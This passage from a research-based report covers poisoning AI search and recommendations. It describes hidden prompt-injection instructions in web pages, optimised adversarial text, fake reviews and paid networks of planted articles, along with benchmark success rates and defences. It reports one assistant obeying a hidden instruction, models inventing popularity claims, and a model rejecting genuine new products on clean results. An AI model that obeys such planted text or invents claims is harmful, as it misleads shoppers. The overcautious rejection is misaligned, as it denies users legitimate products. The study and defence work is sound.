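| Fetched the page and obeyed the hidden instruction | Mistral |
| Fetched it, refused and warned the user | Claude, Grok, Kimi |
| Fetched it and did not follow the instruction | Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE |
| Fetched it but told the user it could not | Perplexity |
| Never fetched it | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI |

The one-in-twelve rate makes the assistants look slightly safer than they were, because three never saw the instruction. Among the nine that fetched the page, the rate was one in nine, or 11%. Perplexity had two runs and the others had one each, so repeating the test could easily give a different count. If the nine were a random sample of assistants, a 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to 48%.

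The test also provides little evidence about suppression, because the hidden instruction asked for praise but did not ask the assistants to hide complaints. Mistral reported the battery problem before adding that the earbuds were the best available. ChatGPT never fetched the page, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT had become more resistant since the *Guardian* tried it.

Search Engine World concludes that hidden instructions are a poor marketing tactic, because three assistants warned the user about the page. This is reasonable for customers who paste a link into a chat, at least when the instruction is as blatant as this one. But a shop's automatic review summary involves no conversation, so the model can't easily warn anyone.

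### One bad review among a hundred

An instruction inside a customer review has to compete with all the other reviews. In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) tested this with 100 Amazon products and 100 reviews of each. They contaminated one review with a command to print that the product was useless, and counted the attack as successful if the output contained "useless". They averaged the results over random orderings because an attacker wouldn't know where the shop's software would place the review.

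A simple version of the command worked 5.9% of the time on average across seven models, and never on four of them. The same approach worked 22.2% of the time in a news task with only six articles per summary. A command may work less often when it is surrounded by more honest text, but differences in length and style between reviews and news articles could also explain the gap.

The researchers then used a computer search to find text that, placed around the command, made it work wherever the review appeared. Average success rose to 99.0%. For most models, the search across ten products took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and the resulting text still worked 97.1% of the time on products not used in the search.

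The search requires access to a model's internal parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Google keep private for their main models. But text developed on five open models still worked 24% of the time on GPT-4o and 87% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more resistant.

The 99% figure may not apply to a real shop for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues built their own summariser and gave it all 100 reviews, but a shop that selects a few representative reviews might never pass the contaminated one to the model. A summary that calls the product useless is also easy to notice. One that looks normal but omits a complaint would be much harder to spot, and counting the word "useless" doesn't measure such omissions.

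No published study appears to have measured how often attempts to remove criticism from AI summaries succeed on a live marketplace. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would have to post fake reviews in a real shop, and outsiders can't normally see which reviews the shop's model received. The evidence that suppression works therefore comes from test pages and laboratory summarisers.

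### Fake criticism of a competitor

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that someone could plant instructions in a product review to make a simple summarising tool boost one product or discredit others. Experiments by Zendel and colleagues suggest that a review may not need to contain instructions to have this effect.

The researchers asked models to recommend providers of ten travel services, such as diving centres and taxi drivers, with 50 questions for each service. A quarter of the reviews on each page were fake. Each fake review claimed that the existing providers posed a serious safety hazard and recommended LocalGems, a company they had invented. None of the reviews contained instructions for the model.

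The models recommended LocalGems in 60.4% of cases. The rate was 8.2% when the fake reviews instead accused the providers of unethical conduct, 6.8% with plain praise for LocalGems, and 0.7% with no fake reviews. The praise test used only three of the four models in the main comparison, but this can't explain such a large gap. In most of the successful attacks, the model ruled out the genuine providers as unsafe, which left only LocalGems.

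Fake praise can still work if it is specific. In another set of reviews, supposed customers compared LocalGems favourably with its rivals on points such as price or the guide's expertise. These reviews succeeded 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six models tested, but only 9.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5. Safety scares also had their lowest success rate on that model, at 22.5%.

On a page with 120 reviews, four fake safety warnings succeeded 74% of the time, nearly as often as 32 did (78%), although the researchers tested this for only one type of service. In the kettle example, the company had to outnumber the complaints about the lid with reviews on several themes. A model is easier to manipulate if one alarming report can decide its output, because the number of customers who had no such problem then has little effect.

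The attack also worked on commercial products. The researchers put a page of reviews online and asked four AI browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times each. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Brave's assistant chose LocalGems every time, Perplexity's Comet did so in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. In the Search Engine World test, four of the eight assistants that answered from the page repeated the unsupported battery claim as fact, and the other four told the user that the evidence was weak.

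As a remedy, Zendel and colleagues told three models not to reject a provider on safety grounds without independent support for the claim, and the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of answers, but they rarely ruled out a provider because of it.

The drawback is that the rule treats a genuine warning from a single customer the same way. If one buyer reports that the Ostrel's handle came off when the kettle was full of boiling water, a model following the rule might mention the report but still recommend the kettle. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows the rule and also fakes the supporting reviews.

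### What consumer law covers

The Consumer Reviews Rule of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took effect in October 2024. It prohibits writing fake reviews, paying for positive ones and suppressing negative ones, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Inside Privacy also reported that the FTC took its first public enforcement step on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The letters are not findings that the companies broke the rule, but violations can cost up to $53,088 each, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

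The FTC has been more lenient towards Rytr, a company whose AI writing tools included one for generating customer reviews. After reaching a settlement with Rytr, the FTC reopened the case on its own initiative and cancelled the order, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) called exceptionally rare.

On 11 May 2026, federal and state authorities sued a company called Premium Home Service, along with its owner, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. The Department of Justice, which took up the case after the FTC notified it, and Illinois's Attorney General allege violations of the reviews rule and other laws, and are seeking civil penalties.

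The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and the misleading publication of reviews since April 2025. Guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the ban, defines a fake review as one that is presented as a person's genuine experience but is not. The CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025) confirms that this includes negative reviews. It also prohibits selling search engine optimisation that relies on fake reviews, which would cover some GEO agencies.

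The UK rules cover information derived from reviews, which the CMA says includes overall summaries. A shop that finds fake reviews must remove them and correct any AI-generated summary they influenced. Shops must also take reasonable steps to prevent fake reviews from appearing, for example by looking for spikes in praise or reviewers who share an internet address.

In March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations into reviews. Two concern the car marketplace Autotrader and Feefo, which moderates reviews for it. According to its *Fake and misleading reviews*, the CMA is examining whether they left one-star reviews unpublished and excluded them from the star ratings. The other investigations concern staff-written reviews, inflated star ratings and discounts in exchange for five-star reviews. The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced the cases, but it can impose fines of up to 10%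 of a company's global turnover. It had also checked more than 100 websites and other publishers of reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes.

*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 consumer investigations under its new powers and settled seven. Those totals include cases about airlines, parking and driving lessons, so they do not measure action against fake reviews.

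Both laws should apply to fake reviews written to influence a model. The UK definition depends on whether the review reflects a genuine experience, not on whether it was aimed at a shopper or a summariser. The 14 fake Ostrel reviews would be illegal, as would an invented safety complaint about a rival.

Rules on reviews are harder to apply to a hidden instruction on a seller's own website, because it isn't a review and doesn't claim to describe anyone's experience. The CMA warns traders not to limit the impact of negative reviews by editing, withholding or removing them, but a seller who tells a model to ignore reviews on another site has done none of those things. Regulators might still be able to use broader laws against misleading customers. The CMA notes that these can apply alongside the ban on fake reviews, and the US complaint against Premium Home Service also relies on Section 5 of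 the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. None of the cases described here, as announced, involves text written for a machine.

The company that runs the AI system also has duties. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said the same consumer protection rules apply to AI agents as to any other product.

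## Fake recommendations in AI search: what controlled experiments show

In controlled experiments, LLMs often recommend products that don't exist when web pages in their input recommend them. The rate depends on the model, the kind of product and the number of pages that make the false claim. Like the earlier tests on Bing Chat and ChatGPT, nearly all of these experiments skip retrieval and put the planted page directly in the model's input.

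### Early experiments

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term generative engine optimisation. They regarded the practice as legitimate and wanted to help small websites get noticed in AI answers. For each query, they took the top five Google results, had an LLM rewrite one of them and had GPT-3.5 answer using all five. They tried nine kinds of rewriting on the test portion of a 10,000-query benchmark. Some changed only the style, while others added quotations, statistics or references.

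The researchers mainly measured the share of the answer's words that cited the page, giving more weight to words near the start. An unedited page scored 19.3%, close to an equal share among five sources. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. When the researchers edited all five pages at once, the lower-ranked pages gained at the expense of the top one. Adding references raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115% and cut the top page's by 30%.

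This measure does not capture whether a page is accurate or whether the answer recommends anything. One of the paper's examples of an added statistic is a 70% rise in the involvement of robots at work, with no source. If AI search favours pages with figures in them, sellers have a reason to add figures, true or not. Later researchers automated the rewriting. For example, *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes software that identifies which features a service favours and edits pages to match.

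In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the machine that cost $199. The researchers then ran a computer search for a string of text, mostly gibberish to a human reader, that would push this machine up the list. Within 100 rounds of the search, the machine was the top recommendation.

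At first, when Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the order of the ten products, the text improved the machine's position in only about 40% of trials. For a second, cheaper machine, it lowered the position about as often as it raised it. The text worked much more reliably when they also shuffled the list during the search for effective text. This search, like the one Wang and colleagues ran on product reviews, needs access to the model's internal parameters.

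Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested commercial services. They put pages for invented products on their own website and asked Bing Copilot to recommend a camera. A hidden instruction on one camera's page made Copilot 2.5 times as likely to recommend it as to recommend a comparable camera. When the invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the instruction raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. Sometimes greeting Bing by name and praising the product was enough, without a command.

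Nestaas and colleagues also studied what happens when several sellers attack at once. With four competing products, the sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but every product got fewer recommendations when all four attacked than when none did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

### How FORGE works

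*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) presents FORGE, a benchmark that tests whether a model will recommend an invented brand only because ordinary-looking pages recommend it. The pages contain no instructions to the model and no optimised text.

They describe the problem formally. Let W be the genuine web and F the planted pages. For a question q, the search engine S returns a set of pages E:

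E = S(q; W ∪ F)

The model then writes an answer from q and E, and the manipulation succeeds if the answer recommends a fake brand. Success requires the search engine to pick pages from F and the model to rely on them. FORGE tests only whether the model relies on them.

Luo and Chen chose 225 products and services in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. They ran a live Chinese-language search for each and saved the first ten usable pages. On each of the top three pages they replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one, and left the address, the rank and the rest of the text alone. They then gave the ten pages to twelve models and asked for recommendations, usually five. The result is

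fooled rate = answers that include the fake brand ÷ (models × products)

An answer counts as manipulated even if the fake brand ranks fifth out of five. The fake brand ranked first in 57% of manipulated answers and in the top three in 84%. In control tests with unaltered pages, none of 275 answers contained a fake brand. With no pages at all, 5 of 1,680 did, all because a real word or nickname happened to match the fake brand's name.

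### How often models recommended the fake

The fooled rate across all twelve models was 42.7%. The last column of the table below shows the rate when Luo and Chen also warned the model about unfamiliar brands, a defence discussed later.

| Model | Fooled rate | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 31% |
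| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 72% |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8% | 73% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake about three times as often as its smaller sibling, Gemini 3 Flash.

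The ranking of the models is uncertain, because it changed when Luo and Chen repeated the test in English, using only three categories and 30 trials per model. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake brand in 60% of the English trials, compared with 22% in the matching Chinese categories, while GPT-5.4's rate barely changed. The categories kept the same order in both languages, with the lowest rate for smartphones, then skincare, and the highest for restaurants.

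Sellers are more likely to write a new page or add a paragraph to an existing one than to swap a brand name. Luo and Chen compared all three methods on a third of the products. The fooled rate was 38% for swapped names, 25% for a promotional paragraph added to an otherwise unchanged page, and 78% for wholly invented reviews. The main results, which used swapped names, may therefore understate how often sellers who write whole articles would succeed. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended the fake in 24% of cases with invented reviews and 47% with swapped names, perhaps because it recognised the reviews as artificial.

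### One page or several

The paper's title is based on a smaller test with six open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 45 digital products. Luo and Chen altered between one and ten of the ten pages, starting from the top.

| Altered pages | Average fooled rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2–27% |
| 2 | 25% | 7–49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16–64% |
| 5 | 50% | 27–78% |
| 7 | 62% | 36–91% |
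| 10 | 78% | 44–100% |

A single altered page at rank 1 got the fake product recommended up to 27% of the time, though only with the two most vulnerable models. For two others the rate was 2%, or one product out of 45. The average across models was 13% when the altered page ranked first and between 1% and 4% when it held any rank from second to tenth. GLM-4.6V-Flash still recommended the fake product 13% of the time when the altered page ranked third.

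Digital products were also the group for which models best resisted fake recommendations in the main test. Luo and Chen didn't test the effect of just one page for restaurants or food supplements, where it might be much larger, or on any of the closed models.

Rank 1 pages are also the most often open to contributions from outsiders. User-generated content made up 52% of the top-ranked pages in the saved results and 25% of those at rank 2. In 74% of queries, at least one of the top three pages was user-generated. A new post would not necessarily rank that high. Someone promoting the Ostrel kettle can open an account on a popular forum in minutes, but the thread at the top of the results may have taken years to get there.

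### Why some products are easier to fake

The fooled rate varied as much by category as by model. It averaged 81.7% for dining, 60.6% for personal services and 60.0% for supplements. Phones and PCs had the lowest average, at 22.8%. Home appliances, the closest category to a kettle, averaged 30.0%.

Luo and Chen think the fooled rate differs between categories because models already know more about some than others. They asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured agreement between two models as the number of brands both named divided by the number either named. The fooled rate tended to be lower in categories with higher agreement, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories. A model that knows the famous smartphone makers can weigh that knowledge against three pages about an unknown brand, but it knows much less about barbecue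 restaurants in Shenzhen.

Another possible reason is the number of different brands that led the pages. In skincare, the ten saved pages had on average 9.5 different leading brands, so a genuine brand rarely led more than one page, while the fake brand led three. For phones and PCs the average was 6.8, so some real brands also led several pages. The number of real brands in a category's pages predicted the fooled rate better than the models' prior knowledge did, although Luo and Chen could test this on only four models. The two explanations are hard to separate because models also know little about each brand in a market with many small ones.

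Shoppers have the least protection in markets with no obvious brand to buy, which are also the markets where asking for a recommendation makes the most sense.

### Reasoning and invented popularity

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In FORGE, this made two open-weight models easier to fool. Luo and Chen ran both models on all 225 products with reasoning on and then off. Switching it off lowered the fooled rate from 56.9% to 38.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 80.4% to 71.6% for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

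The size of the effect is uncertain. Qwen3.5-9B scored 45.8% on the same products in the main test, 11 points below its score with reasoning on in this test, so some of the 18-point gap may be variation between runs.

Longer reasoning was correlated with rejecting the fake brand. Across the six open-weight models, the median reasoning was 7,983 characters long when the model mentioned the brand and rejected it, and 1,360 when it recommended the brand. The longer reasoning may not have caused the rejections, since a model may well write more because it has already found something odd.

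Models that recommended the fake product also made up reasons to buy it. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 said that an invented brand was frequently recommended in technical communities and had survived repeated drop tests. Neither claim was on the altered pages. Using a list of 14 typical phrases, Luo and Chen found 1.5 to 11 times as many claims of popularity in answers that recommended the fake as in the others. They didn't compare this with how often models embellish genuine brands. But shoppers who don't know a brand will probably look for signs that other people trust it, and here the model supplies them without the seller having to write any.

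### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen tried four defences against the three altered pages.

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about unfamiliar brands | Fooled rate up 10.5 points | Not measured |
| Keep only brands the model names unaided | 95% removed | 68% |
| Keep only brands on at least four of the ten pages | 90% removed | 63% |
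| Put more credible sites first | 17% removed | None |

The warning told models to distrust unfamiliar brands without support from several independent sources. It raised the fooled rate by 24 percentage points on average for the closed models and lowered it by 3 points for the open-weight ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning makes a model examine a brand it would otherwise ignore.

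A simpler explanation is that the fake brand met the warning's condition of support from several sources. It appeared on three separate pages, while 49% of the genuine brands that the models recommended appeared on fewer than three. A model that took the warning literally and counted pages would have preferred the fake to many real products. FORGE can't distinguish these explanations, but the second would mean that such a warning is risky whenever one party can write several of the sources.

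The two filters work on the finished answer. They remove nearly all the fakes but also about two thirds of the genuine recommendations, so a shopper who asked for five products would get about two. The filter based on the model's knowledge would also remove any good product too new or too obscure for the model to name, which could include an honestly described Ostrel.

Another weakness of the filter that counts pages is that Luo and Chen set its threshold at four knowing that the fake brand was on exactly three pages. At a threshold of three, the filter caught only 2% of the fakes. A seller could respond to a threshold of four by planting a fourth page. Raising the threshold to five would increase the loss of genuine recommendations to 74%.

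Re-ranking puts news media and brands' own sites first, shops next and user-generated content last. It lowered the fooled rate of the six open-weight models from 50.4% to 42.1%. In 219 cases it stopped the model from recommending the fake, but in 106 others the model recommended the fake only after re-ranking. Re-ranking may work better in practice than in this experiment, because Luo and Chen altered whatever pages were in the top three, including news and company sites that an outside seller couldn't normally write on. If real planted content is mostly on forums and blogs, re-ranking would push more of it down.

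### SearchGEO: more kinds of deception

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared several kinds of planted content. Their benchmark, SearchGEO, has 44 English questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each paired with an invented product or service for the model to endorse. Thirteen models could search any number of times before answering. They received saved Google results in which planted content had replaced the first result or the first three.

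| Planted content | Average success rate | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search snippet, neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Visible, ordinary-looking claims worked far better than any hidden text. Among the hidden texts, false facts worked better than commands. This is consistent with FORGE, which had no commands for a model to refuse.

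The two benchmarks produced opposite results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In SearchGEO, Claude never endorsed the fake product, while Gemini endorsed it in 31.4% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. In FORGE, Gemini was the most resistant model, and Claude recommended the fake product about half the time.

Language may explain Gemini's result, since its fooled rate in FORGE was also much higher in English. For Claude, the origin of the text may matter more. Chen, Ren and colleagues had an LLM write their planted pages, and Claude often flagged the content as looking coordinated. FORGE's altered pages were genuine apart from a name, so they contained few signs of manipulation. In FORGE, too, Claude was fooled less often when the whole page was invented. A buyer of AI services could draw opposite conclusions from the two rankings.

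Chen, Ren and colleagues also varied the number of planted results, testing only Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two seemingly independent sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference. FORGE also found that more pages were more effective, but it didn't separate the effect of new sources from that of repetition.

The studies differ on whether a planted page's rank in the search results matters. Chen, Ren and colleagues planted three sources and found no significant difference between placing them at the top, middle or bottom of the results. In FORGE, a page below rank 1 had almost no effect. But FORGE moved only one page, and three sources that agree may stand out at any rank. The studies also used different models, so neither result shows how much rank matters in general.

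In SearchGEO, attacks succeeded less often when models were warned to rank sources by quality, check that sites were authentic, look for independent confirmation and watch for injected commands. The success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. In FORGE, however, a warning more than tripled the rate for Gemini 3 Flash. The two warnings were worded differently, and in SearchGEO a suspicious model could run another search and might get clean results. Developers evidently can't assume that a sensible-sounding warning will help, and have to test it with their own model and search tools.

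Some failed attacks still shifted the model's answer. Chen, Ren and colleagues had an LLM score how far each answer moved towards the seller's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When three sources cited one another but the model did not endorse the product, 15% of answers moved by at least 0.3 compared with the answer to clean results. A fooled rate does not capture these shifts. One weakness of the scoring is that the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models tested, though a Claude model's check of a sample agreed with it.

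Models can also be too suspicious. In a side experiment, the researchers asked for add-ons ("skills") for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program. When three planted sources recommended an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time. But even with clean search results, Claude denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on for it was legitimate. A model that rejects everything unfamiliar will avoid every fake, but it will also reject genuine new products.

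### SIREN: promoting a real business

Most sellers have a real product and want it to rank higher. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked each model for the best restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in various cities and saved the pages it retrieved. They then chose a business that the model had left out or ranked last, and edited one page that mentioned it.

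Another instance of Sonnet 5 wrote the edits. It saw the ranking that each edit produced and had up to 20 attempts to get the business to first place. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. With the original pages, the business never came first in 160 repeats. When the researchers reused the successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time overall (94% for Haiku and 58% for Sonnet).

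The 50% success rate applies to an attacker who keeps trying. Only 12 of the 124 trials, about 10%, succeeded at the first attempt. The total includes 32 trials of techniques that Caville and colleagues chose for their earlier success, and without those trials the rate was 43.5%. The trials covered only four queries, each with two models, so the percentages could be quite different for other queries.

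Claims again worked better than instructions. When the edit was visible text in the body of the page, a claim or a ready-made ranking put the business in first place in 10 of 12 trials, and an instruction did so in 2 of 12. In one run with a tour operator, general praise had little effect. The business rose to second place and later to first after the edits imitated the ratings and review counts that Sonnet had cited for its competitors. Sonnet attributed these invented figures to the operator when it ranked the business second, but stated them as facts when it ranked the business first.

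Changing a single page was often enough in this experiment, whereas in FORGE, changing a single page below rank 1 had almost no effect. Caville and colleagues chose the page because it mentioned the business, not because of its rank. But they rewrote it repeatedly until it worked, while Luo and Chen changed one name and tried once. The three benchmarks' success rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

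| | FORGE | SearchGEO | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker promotes | Invented brand | Invented product or service | Real business |
| Pages altered | 3 of 10 in the main test | 1 or 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 to 28 |
| What counts as success | Any place in the answer | A recommendation, according to an LLM judge | First place |
| Attempts | 1 | 1 | Up to 20 |
| Success rate | 13.3–73.8% by model | 0–31.4% by model | 50% of trials |

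### What if the search never finds the page?

In all three benchmarks the planted text is sure to reach the model, or at least its search results. *AgenticGEO* (2026) gives the usual set-up in symbols. If D is the set of retrieved pages, d the seller's original page and d′ the rewritten version, the model answers from

D′ = (D \ {d}) ∪ {d′}

The rewritten page replaces the old one, and every other page stays the same. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), this has become the standard way to compare GEO methods because it separates the effect of the text from changes in the search results. The early experiments did much the same. Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the page would be retrieved. Nestaas and colleagues told the service which website to search in most tests, because their test pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to return them.

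The chance of changing a real answer is smaller:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(success once retrieved)

Suppose a fake article about the Ostrel comes first in the results for one kettle question in twenty, and otherwise doesn't appear. Even if it changes the model's answer 27% of the time when it appears, it would affect only 1.35% of answers to kettle questions.

FORGE's altered pages also kept the rank that the original pages had earned with a real brand, an established site and perhaps years of links, an advantage that a new page lacks. Changing the text could change a page's rank, but the saved results couldn't reflect that.

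Many systems also re-sort the pages after the search and pass only the best ones to the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tests this step. The experiment starts with ten saved pages, the tenth of which contains the attack. In the first version, the model gets all ten in their original order. In the second, a program called a reranker re-sorts them first, and in the third, the model gets only the reranker's top five. A further test repeats the search itself with the altered page in the index. Caville and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on text supplied directly to the model may fail to reach it after retrieval and reranking.

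The benchmarks are still useful despite this assumption. A seller can publish many pages, aim them at many questions and keep those that rank. Ranking is probably easiest for questions about obscure products with few competing pages, and models may also have the least information about those products. Luo and Chen cite a March 2026 broadcast on Chinese state television, which showed that commercial operators could get a fake brand into AI assistants' top recommendations within hours. Fake pages can therefore get through the search step, but only tests on live services can show how often.

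## Paid content networks and the sources AI search cites

Outside the laboratory, a planted page has to get into the search results, and agencies sell this as a service. The best evidence about these agencies comes from China, where a television programme exposed the trade in March 2026 and researchers later mapped nearly 2,000 accounts that appear to take part in it.

### How the trade works

Suppose the company that makes the Ostrel kettle hires a GEO agency. Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital media industry alliance in Beijing, described the usual process in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). For the kettle, it would go roughly like this:

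1. The company and the agency choose which AI services to target and list the questions that buyers might ask, from "best travel kettle" to narrow ones about a single feature.
2. The agency collects the company's specifications and press releases and turns them into articles. A dishonest agency adds ranked lists with the Ostrel at the top, "expert" tests and invented customer reviews.
3. It publishes the articles, mostly through accounts it controls on UGC platforms.
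4. AI search retrieves some of them when a shopper asks a matching question.
5. The agency puts the same questions to the AI services before and after the campaign. If the Ostrel was missing before and now appears with the intended description, the agency has delivered.

An agency employee told the newspaper that they also pay industry and local news sites to publish articles, because models give those sites more weight. Accounts on self-publishing platforms are cheaper and accept articles that a news site would reject.

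The buyers are often small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns. Wang said that makers of health products, cosmetics and small appliances are especially keen, because margins are high and industry standards are weak. Three-month subscriptions cost from $520 to $4,765, according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that monitors Chinese media. Estimates of the Chinese market's size in 2025 differ too widely to be of much use. Analysys's *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026) puts it at 250 million yuan, while a white paper cited by China Trade News (2026) puts it at 4.2 billion yuan, about 17 times as much.

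The before-and-after check is poor evidence that a campaign worked, because AI answers vary even when nothing has changed. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI services each question three times. In 29% of cases, a particular brand appeared in some of the three answers but not all of them. An agency that asks once before the campaign and several times afterwards will sometimes see an improvement by chance.

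### The March 2026 broadcast

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) covered the trade in its annual consumer-rights programme. The news site Huanqiu carries CCTV's written account, *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System from an online shop and used it to promote the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that did not exist. The program wrote more than ten articles with invented user feedback and features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". It then posted two of them through accounts the insider had set up.

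Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. The model's answer included the invented features and a claim that the wristband would suit middle-aged and older users. The answer was easy to influence because presumably no other page described an Apollo-9 wristband.

The insider then published 11 articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and a user review. This time, when asked generally for health wristband recommendations, two models recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top. The speed that Luo and Chen cite from the broadcast, a matter of hours, therefore applies only to the earlier question, which named the product.

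Unlike the benchmarks, the demonstration included the search step. But CCTV didn't identify the models or say how many the insider had tried, so the success rate is unknown. China Media Project describes the method as embedding hidden instructions, whereas CCTV's account mentions only visible articles. At least one model was still recommending the wristband 12 hours after the programme, according to *Hunan Daily* (2026).

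The head of the company behind the software told CCTV that businesses want to "poison" AI answers while hoping that others won't. Nestaas and colleagues found the same prisoner's dilemma when several sellers attacked at once.

### What regulators and agencies did next

China's Advertising Law already requires advertising to be identifiable, and a 2024 enforcement guide extends this to unlabeled online articles that promote goods, as Tang and colleagues explain.

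On 30 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). An English version of the notice on GMT8 Press lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning". In July the regulator reported in its bulletin *中央网信办专项行动* (2026) that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts. Those totals cover every kind of AI misuse, including unregistered models and missing labels on AI-generated content, so they don't show how many GEO accounts it closed.

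The market regulator, a separate body, issued a guide on 3 June about advertisements that cite rankings and statistics. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, explain that the guide targets companies that invent a tiny category to come first in it. An advertiser can no longer justify a "number one" claim with a ranking that covers an area smaller than a province or a category narrower than the official industry classification. A title like "best leak-free travel kettle in Haidian" would be too narrow in both area and category.

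Local authorities also fined at least two agencies 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) each. Yang (2026) reports in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* that Beijing officials penalised one of them, Baifu Technology, in June for false claims about itself. The company had bought six plaques honouring itself and published an invented AI search result that gave it a score of 99.6 and 49% of the market. It had adapted competitors' marketing and posted it on several platforms to improve its own ranking in AI search. Baifu accepted the decision but said the problem concerned only its own publicity and had not affected its clients.

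IThome's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026) reports that the other fine went to a small agency in Shenzhen that had worked out what AI services tend to index and mass-produced false rankings. A fine of this size is about one and a half times the price of the most expensive three-month subscription, so it probably won't deter an agency with many clients.

In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had continued and that the exposure had made it better known. Agencies that had offered to influence a model's answers now offered to improve the "accuracy" of how models understand a brand.

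### From two paid articles to 1,985 accounts

Paid articles look like ordinary ones, and the accounts that publish them don't reveal that they work together. Tang and colleagues therefore identified two accounts that published paid content by ordering two articles promoting a fictitious company from a commercial GEO agency. One account was on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other was on 360kuai, a news platform owned by the search company Qihoo 360.

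The researchers found the other accounts through client names, which every paid article has to mention. An LLM identified possible client names in the titles of an account's articles. The researchers' software then removed generic terms and well-known brands, searched the platforms for the remaining names, and collected the accounts that had used them in titles. The researchers also searched Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

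They accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and did at least one of the following:

- promoted two or more clients
- used the same or a very similar title as another account for the same client
- posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

The software then looked for new client names in the accepted accounts' articles and repeated the search. It stopped searching a platform when few of the accounts it found there were new.

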